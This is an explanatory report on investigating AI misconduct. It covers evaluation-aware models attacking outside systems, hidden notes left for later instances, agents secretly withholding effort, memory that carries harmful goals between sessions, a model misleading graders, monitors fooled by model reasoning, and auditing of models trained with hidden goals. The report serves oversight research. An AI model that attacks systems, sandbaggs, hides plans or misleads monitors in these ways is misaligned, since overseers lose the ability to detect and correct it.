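A single transcript can also make a model look more careful than it is. In another of the September cases, an internal Anthropic model attacked outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, and never when the company's name was fictional. The name mattered, but the model may have stopped in the original run by luck.

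### Better training or suspicion of a test

Newer Claude models did much better in AISI's broader test.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's October inquiry suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. The September assessment contains some evidence for this. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, although that test did not measure attacks.

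AISI says newer models may instead behave better because they suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Claude models considered it much more often, and models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. Both explanations could be true, and AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

The problem has grown with newer models. In December the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose such a model made no attacks in 300 runs. Only about 12 of those runs would contain no stated suspicion, and finding no attacks in 12 runs is compatible with a true attack rate as high as 22 per cent. Even in those 12 runs, the model may have suspected a test without writing so.

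A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. A test can then overstate the danger, since the model may attack only because it thinks nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent is hard to interpret. But models sometimes say this when everything is real, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

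The figures also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's September replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. The same models attempted delivery in 1 per cent or less of runs in AISI's broader test. An investigator who wants to know how a model would have behaved in a particular incident needs to test it in a close copy of that incident rather than rely on either figure.

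### What a search of transcripts can miss

Anthropic found the first three incidents in its September assessment by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a group of other transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. They included a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

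Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The first search missed the January transcript because it covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could reach the internet, and Anthropic was wrong about which runs could. The second search depended much less on that belief but still started from internet access, so it could have missed an agent that did damage inside Anthropic's own systems without leaving signs of an internet connection.

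A model's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI attack, because they concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's staff had been misled in much the same way in July, when they drew their conclusion from the model's statements about its situation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. For the September assessment, researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the PyPI results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. Those copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident,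 the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1 per cent.

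## Notes left for later instances as evidence of scheming

If an agent's covert plan takes several sessions, the agent may have to write part of it down. An operator reading the memory log could then discover the plan before any harm is done, rather than reconstruct the agent's reasons afterwards.

### Hidden notes in a test of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, to examine an early version. The system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model, quotes Apollo's summary. Apollo found that the model sometimes tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future instances of itself. It interpreted all of these as efforts to undermine the developers' intentions, though they probably would not have worked. It advised Anthropic not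 to deploy this version, even internally.

The prompts probably contributed a lot to this. Most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The early version also followed harmful system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) far too readily, a fault Anthropic had not yet corrected. Anthropic concluded that this fault explained most, but not all, of Apollo's findings, and still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

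Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model. Based on its own similar scenarios, it judged that the finished model behaved roughly like models already in use, and it found no coherent hidden goals. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible".

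A hidden message to a later instance has little use except to influence that instance, so the notes are fairly good evidence that the agent was acting with a purpose during the test. But because the prompts usually supplied the goal, the notes are weak evidence that the agent has a lasting goal of its own.

Two other tests in the system card show why notes for later instances need careful reading. In one, the model found evidence that its developers would retrain it for a mercenary group's weapons work. As far as it could tell, it copied itself to an outside server. It then wrote a signed log of its reasons for future instances, which reads more like a confession than a plot. In the other test, the system prompt told the model that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers and pointed it to a file of notes on its earlier efforts. The model read the notes and followed their instructions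 without questioning whether to continue. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to what looked like the model's own earlier instructions, since the model rarely started such an escape itself. An agent may therefore carry out a stored plan that it never formed.

### Notes and memory in the reports of 2026

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article about the company's August risk report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. The agents had to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. One agent reasoned that this amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents followed its example. The automated scores still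 looked normal, and staff opened the notebook only after three days, when progress seemed slow.

The agents withheld effort without telling anyone directly, which resembles scheming. But the first agent had written its decision plainly in a notebook that staff could read, so calling it covert overstates the secrecy. The evidence was there from the start, and Anthropic could have found it sooner by reading the notebook.

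Models have also left instructions for themselves outside any notebook. According to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models had written unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. A log that covers only the memory tool would miss these instructions.

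Das and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether notes can carry a bad goal from one session to the next. In the first of two sessions, the system prompt gave an agent a bad goal or disposition, but the agent lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it. In the second session, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task inherited the first agent's memory and could take the harmful action. In one scenario, the first agent considered a folder dangerous but could not delete it. The second agent deleted it while saving some code, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

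| First agent's prompt | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| States the bad goal | 58% |
| Describes only values that could lead to it | 18% |
| Neutral | 0% |

The results cover 20 scenarios and pool ten models. They aren't an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in practice, because the researchers searched for prompts that would produce it.

The second session is misleading for an investigator because its log would show an agent reading a note and doing harm, although the agent started with no bad goal. The agent also often seemed not to be waiting for the right moment. In runs with the stated goal, it attempted the harmful action in 72 per cent of cases with an opportunity and 32 per cent of cases without one. Provenance helps trace the note to the first session, but checks designed to catch a stranger's text would pass this note because a trusted agent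 wrote it.

How readily a later agent continues earlier sabotage also varies by model. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes UK AISI tests that started models partway through an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly, but did not start sabotage unprompted.

### When a plan needs stored state

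A later instance knows what an earlier one discovered only if something carries the information across. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) shows this with a program that had two interchangeable login modules and nothing in the code to show which one the team had chosen. Agents in a new session picked the wrong module every time without memory and never with it. The result was the same for a frontier model and for Haiku, a smaller one, though the researchers ran only five trials of each. A covert plan also needs storage if it depends on a fact learned last week or on several instances doing different parts.

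Anthropic relied on a similar argument in an April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview. An instance could share a complex plan with other instances only through text channels, such as code and internal messages, which staff or automated monitors read. Anthropic expected that somebody would probably notice a plan that spread to hundreds of instances over a few days. The argument is weaker for fast attacks and irreversible damage, and it doesn't cover text that monitors can't interpret or channels that nobody monitors.

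Some plans need no memory, because instances of a model share the same parameters and may make the same decision in similar circumstances. Anthropic's assessment gives the example of a model that undermines safety research by doing slightly worse work whenever it has an easy chance. Each instance could do this without a message from the others, and perhaps without writing out any reasoning. A memory log that shows no sign of such a plan would therefore be almost no evidence against it.

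The same similarity can make independent agents look coordinated. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents running one small model still appeared to coordinate in a second round of tests, but mostly because they happened to store items under the same name (a key collision).

An agent may also write a plan somewhere the log doesn't cover. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the first agent wrote its goal to an ordinary file in 74 per cent of sessions. The second agent carried out the goal in only 11 per cent of runs, because it had to come across the file during its own work. With the memory tool, the rate for the same combinations of model and scenario was 71 per cent. An operator therefore learns more from a log that covers every place where an agent can leave text for a later session.

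Even in a complete log, a note that carries a harmful goal may look ordinary. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 screen the text of each note, without any other context, before it was stored. Screening cut the rate at which goals were carried out from 48 to 14 per cent in plainly harmful scenarios, but only from 68 to 40 per cent in scenarios where the act was wrong because of its context. Notes in the latter scenarios often resembled routine policies or lessons from experience.

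The notes were easier to judge with others for comparison. To measure how often the first agent had stored its goal, the researchers showed a model each note alongside notes the same agent wrote for the same task under a neutral prompt. The model's verdicts matched human labels on all 24 notes the researchers checked. Operators can't fully copy this method because they don't have a version of their agent that they know is free of the suspected goal.

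Later agents can sometimes give the warning themselves. In one scenario, the researchers ran unrelated sessions between the two main ones, and in the eleventh, an agent recorded in memory that the earlier note was malicious. But in five of the eight combinations where memory grew substantially, the goal remained about as effective after 100 unrelated sessions.

### A million sessions and ten schemers

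Rare events are hard to detect even with a good detector. Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 involve scheming. A program that reads the memory log catches 90 per cent of the scheming sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. (All these numbers are invented.) It produces

0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 1 alarm in 112 is real, so an operator who treated every alarm as proof would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The program is still useful for deciding which sessions to read. At ten minutes each, one person could check all 1,009 alarms in about 168 hours, but could never read a million sessions.

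Now suppose the operator checks each alarm against a second source, such as server records that the agent can't alter. This source confirms 80 per cent of scheming sessions and wrongly implicates 1 per cent of innocent ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the two can be combined by multiplying the odds of scheming by each source's ratio of hits to false alarms:

(10 / 999,990) × (0.9 / 0.001) × (0.8 / 0.01) ≈ 0.72

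Odds of 0.72 to 1 are a probability of about 42 per cent.

| Evidence | Scheming sessions flagged, on average | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory log alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Log and independent second source | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Log and a second source that repeats 30% of the log's false alarms | 7.2 | 300 | 2% |

The second source also rejects about two of the nine real cases. Its benefit depends mostly on whether its errors are independent of the first source's, as the last row shows. A second AI model reading the same notes might misread the same harmless phrases. An agent's chain of thought is a better check, but training can distort it. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, scoring systems accidentally had access to some models' reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a high score.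 Mythos Preview, whose reasoning was exposed most, was also noticeably better at concealing misconduct from monitors that read its reasoning.

The assumed false-alarm rate would be hard to establish. Even if all 24 notes that Das and colleagues checked by hand had been innocent, correct verdicts on all of them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need to check about 3,000 innocent notes and get no false alarms.

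The number of sessions that involve scheming is even less certain. Anthropic's April assessment provides a rough comparison. When Mythos Preview broke instructions to get around a technical obstacle, it was usually open about it. An automated search found that it had been dishonest about such an act, or had tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million single responses. Anthropic found no link to a hidden goal, so even these cases may not be scheming. The search could also have missed some. If only 2 sessions in the invented million involved scheming, about 1 alarm in 560 would be real.

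A plan spread over several sessions gives the operator one advantage. If the log records which sessions retrieved a note, an operator who confirms one alarm may be able to find all the other sessions that used the same note.

### Anecdotes and loaded descriptions

Two months after the Claude Opus 4 system card, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised the methods researchers were using to show that AI models scheme. The paper, from UK AISI, compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

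Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming claims often rest on anecdotes, that studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and exaggerate their results. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

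They also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model that receives conflicting instructions about shutting down may sometimes keep running. It might be just as inconsistent if it had to recommend one dessert after learning that another was better, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

Several of these criticisms apply to the notes Apollo reported. Apollo's summary mentions "instances" without giving a rate, and the tests had no ordinary prompt for comparison. The phrase "hidden notes to future instances of itself" also implies a motive and a lasting identity. A plainer account would state where the model wrote the text, who could read it, and what instructions it contained.

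Defenders of scheming research accept much of the criticism, especially that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need controls. But they argue that other claims need less evidence. A single example can refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, and a sufficiently sophisticated act can show that a model is capable of it. On this view, the notes Apollo reported are adequate evidence that the early version could leave messages for its successors, whatever they show about its tendencies. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes its summer 2026 simulations, which covered models from six developers, as what it finds when it actively looks for such failures.

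Summerfield and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They agree that anecdotes can highlight risks, but they compare an isolated case to a single serve that a tennis player wrongly calls out. An observer would have to see repeated calls to tell whether the player was cheating or had made a mistake.

The disagreement over language is sharper. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to lock up dissidents on stage reveals little about the actor's own wishes. Defenders of words like "believes" and "wants" reply that the comparison supports them, because those words can describe a character, and users deal with the character that a model normally plays. They add that strategic deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs. The actor comparison still matters for memory logs, because a note written under an "at any cost" prompt is evidence about the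 character that the prompt created. An investigator needs notes from ordinary sessions to learn whether the model's usual character would also write such a note.

The experiments by Das and colleagues answer some of the criticism because they use repeated runs, a neutral control and a harmful act that software can identify without interpreting motives. The result for explicitly stated goals may still be little more than instruction-following. The 18 per cent for prompts that described only values is harder to dismiss, even though the researchers selected those prompts for their effect. The paper's use of "concealed" is also open to the objection. It counts a harmful act as concealed if the agent's output to the user doesn't reveal it, which could include cases where the agent just left the act out of its report.

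Summerfield and colleagues object to the view that weaker evidence of scheming is acceptable because a missed case could be catastrophic. They argue that the stakes should not change anyone's estimate of whether scheming occurred. The stakes can reasonably change how an operator responds. In the invented example, an alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real could justify suspending an agent's access while someone reads the transcript, but not announcing that the agent had schemed.

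## Models trained to have a hidden goal

Nobody knows what lasting goals, if any, the early version of Claude Opus 4 had when it left notes for later instances, so nobody can check whether an interpretation of those notes is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to pursue a particular goal and hide it, then asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. In these experiments, a record of what the model did has rarely been enough to identify the goal, and older theory explains why.

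### From behaviour back to a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed policy was the best possible one and described the set of all reward functions for which that would be true. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R, then R belongs to the set when

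V(observed policy, R) ≥ V(any other policy, R)

from every starting situation.

The set always contains many reward functions, including one that gives 0 for everything, because every policy then earns the same total. A program therefore needs another rule for choosing among them, and IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have used different rules for different applications. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives one answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researchers, and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

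The hospital audits of Tschantz and colleagues were easier in this respect than inverse reinforcement learning, because the auditors only had to check whether one known purpose could have produced a log, rather than consider every purpose that could have.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments can remove some of the rest. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can fail if the agent may plan badly.

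### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy must infer both the planner and the reward function, and any reward function can fit any policy given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that deletes backups might have a reward function that favors preserving them and a planner that consistently chooses the wrong action.

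When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. They construct three explanations that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent has habits and no goal |
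| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent dislikes everything it does and always chooses the worst option |

Any planner and reward function that fit a policy must together contain enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few lines of code, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. The true pair is probably more complex. For a person, it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number seen a moment earlier changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is more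 complex but do not prove it.

Simplicity provably can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The observer in this argument already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further logs or reruns would add nothing. The observer still lacks assumptions about which goals are likely or how competent the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's motives.

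One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. The true explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. The proof excludes such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as reasonable.

### Two goals that leave the same log

Suppose the shop's agent sometimes makes errors when it imports orders. It records each error in memory and later decides whether to delete the note. Its goal might be to keep only useful notes, or to hide its errors from the owner. The table shows invented values for deleting the note, where keeping it is worth 0.

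| Situation | Times in the log | Value of deleting, if the goal is tidiness | Value of deleting, if the goal is concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the error | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| The agent could not repair the error | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The investigator also needs an assumption about competence. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the better action and makes random mistakes, which become rarer as the stakes rise. If deleting is worth *v*, the probability that the agent deletes the note is

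e<sup>v</sup> / (1 + e<sup>v</sup>)

This is about 95 per cent when *v* is 3 and 5 per cent when *v* is −3.

Whether the agent's goal is concealment or tidiness, we would expect it to delete about 38 notes after 40 repaired errors. Any pattern of deletions in these cases is equally probable under either goal, so no number of them would change the odds. But if the agent deletes its note about a single error it has not repaired, that deletion is about 20 times as probable under concealment as under tidiness, and even odds become about 20 to 1 in favor of concealment. An investigator who can rerun the agent doesn't have to wait for such a case, because they can damage an import beyond repair and see whether the agent deletes the note.

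The factor of 20 depends on the mistakes being random. Suppose the tidy agent treats an error as repaired once it has run a repair script, whether or not the script worked. It would then delete the note in the new situation 95 per cent of the time as well, and a hundred repetitions would only reinforce the wrong conclusion. The investigator would need to make a further change to rule out this explanation, such as adding a line just before the decision stating that the repair had failed.

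The stranger explanations are easier to dismiss. An agent that wanted to keep its notes but always chose the worst action would be very unlikely to import orders successfully on other nights. One could still claim that it chooses the worst action only when it handles notes, but nobody would have a reason to believe that. The best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that well-chosen interventions and modest assumptions about competence can quickly narrow the set of possible goals. An investigator rarely needs the exact reward function, because it is usually enough to tell tidying from concealment.

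However, the investigator in this example already suspected concealment and so knew which situation to create. Finding a goal that nobody suspects is harder, and experiments on models trained to have a hidden goal give some idea of how much harder.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. The objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training.

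*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained in two stages. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly from Oxford. According to these documents, the paper had found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called it "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

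A log of this model's conversations would show chocolate in unlikely recipes and dozens of other oddities. These could be 47 separate habits or the result of one motive. An investigator could tell which by checking whether the model also acts on the five biases left out of the second stage, since it would have reason to do so only if it were pursuing high scores. But the investigator could think of this test only after learning that the list of biases existed.

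*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a game that tested whether auditors with different kinds of access to a model could find its hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, could reveal it.

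Even that success seems to have depended on the training data. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same model to AI auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

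Training data can help because it is independent of the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds the fake paper doesn't have to guess which goal explains the chocolate, because the documents list chocolate as something reward models score highly. More data isn't always better, though. In a later version of the game, AI auditors who could search only the first-stage text did better than those who could search everything. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately. The second group seemed to assume the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

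The method is limited outside experiments. An operator that rents a model usually can't see its training data. The developer can, but a real goal might not come from any particular set of documents.

### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

A test with one model and four teams can't show which methods generally work, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

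The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus 50 ready-made transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool meant to make the model's internal activity more honest | 22.3% |
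| Chat, plus varied openings that force the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best methods all relied on behaviour. This does not contradict the auditing game, because none of them resembles reading a log. A second AI model wrote many different inputs, and the investigator saw how the target responded to each. For example, no internal tool helped expose the bias of the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies and found the bias in 29 of 32 runs.

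The row with 50 transcripts is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a log. Petri, an automated testing program, ran each model through 106 fixed scenarios and kept the 50 most worrying or unusual results. Investigators who read summaries of these transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions as investigators without them, and half of those who read them spent their questions on ideas taken from the transcripts. With the summaries, investigators identified a model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. A record of the wrong situations can therefore make an investigation worse by drawing attention to them.

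Evidence of a goal is also easy to miss. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked up concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not work out what the model was doing.

Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. Across all tools, investigators identified 51.3 per cent of behaviours when models learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2 per cent when models learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, investigators did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired a hidden goal by accident, so neither figure can be used to predict how an audit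 of a real model would go.

These success rates also don't measure how often an investigator would flag a model with no planted behaviour, because every model had one and an investigator could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include two harmless models. A person working with an AI auditor flagged neither of them and identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. Five models are too few to establish an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

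Behavioural methods do worst when the hidden goal rarely affects what the model does. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in a narrow set of circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Their fixed tests never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about; knowing the circumstances was not enough. When the auditor did know the politician, no technique succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time. An AI monitor that read the training data could pick out the examples responsible for the loyalty.

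Behaviour was also not enough to identify the deliberately underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Only one team took part, and it examined only ten models, so the game can't provide a detection rate. Several tools that examine a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming, which makes it much easier to find a method that separates those models from the rest.

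### Turning internal activity into text

As a model processes each piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These are part of the computation that is missing between lines 6 and 7 of the shop's log. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that translates activations into words, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

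average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. The tools they evaluated recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To start them off with ordinary language, the researchers trained them on summaries written by Claude. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was apparently in the plain meaning.

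They also tested whether a description captured something that influenced the model. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This counterfactual rerun changes the model's internal state but not its context, so the model has no extra sentence to react to. The technique is still rough, and a similar attempt to change the rhyme in a poem worked about half the time and sometimes produced strange text.

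In another case, a calculation tool returned a wrong answer, 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive, and they used a separate method to confirm that it had worked out 491 before using the tool.

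In the second case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, against its instructions and added a line to its script saying it had not used one. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, although it wrote nothing about doing so. Both models had omitted or misstated something, and their outputs alone would not have shown that one was probably trying to deceive and the other was not.

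The model from the auditing game is a stricter test because its goal is known. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors with the tool, but without the training data, identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other internal tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The tool helped auditors connect the model's oddities to a single cause, but it did not help them find many more oddities.

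The success rate improved but is still low. If ten audits were independent, there would be a 72 to 80 per cent chance that at least one found the motivation, but an investigator who did not already know the answer would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe. The result also depended on which part of the model the tool read. Descriptions of activity just before the model's midpoint mentioned the reward model, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

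The descriptions can also be wrong, and they often include details absent from the text the model was processing, such as a quotation or a king's name. An investigator can catch these errors by checking the text, but has no similar check for a false statement about what the model was thinking. Claims are more often true when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur over several neighbouring words. These patterns were found in claims about the text and may not hold for claims about motives.

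Asking direct questions about an activation, an approach developed in *LatentQA*, has the further problem that a question such as "Was the agent hiding an error?" suggests an answer the tool can elaborate on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of their question-answering tools by about 10 per cent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more limited tool that identifies concepts the model represents partway through its computation but doesn't write sentences about them.

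The autoencoder also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to examine every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens. An investigator has to choose a few moments to examine, and a memory log can help with that choice. In the shop's case, the obvious ones are the retrieval of the disk policy, the removal of the error note and the deletion of the backups. The investigator would also need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

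Developers are nevertheless directing more of their research towards such tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed at a full account of how models work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators less to read.

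Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. If one of these tools described the shop's agent as hiding a failed import when the agent removed its note, an investigator would have good reason to create an error that the agent could not repair and see whether it deleted a note again.

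## Logging rules and legal responsibility

Customers who lose money because the shop can't restore their orders can claim compensation before anyone has tested the agent's motives. A court would consider whether the people and companies behind the agent were at fault, and some claims don't require fault at all, so claimants seldom need to prove the agent's purpose. A memory log may matter more as evidence of what a person knew or told the agent to do.

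### Grades of fault

Criminal law grades a person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, has four grades. The table applies them to the shop's owner, as if a prosecutor blamed the owner for the destruction of the old orders.

| Grade | The person's state of mind | A record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the result | The owner's instruction to get rid of the old orders before an inspection |
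| Knowledge | Was practically certain of the result | A note, read by the owner, that tonight's job will delete the only copy |
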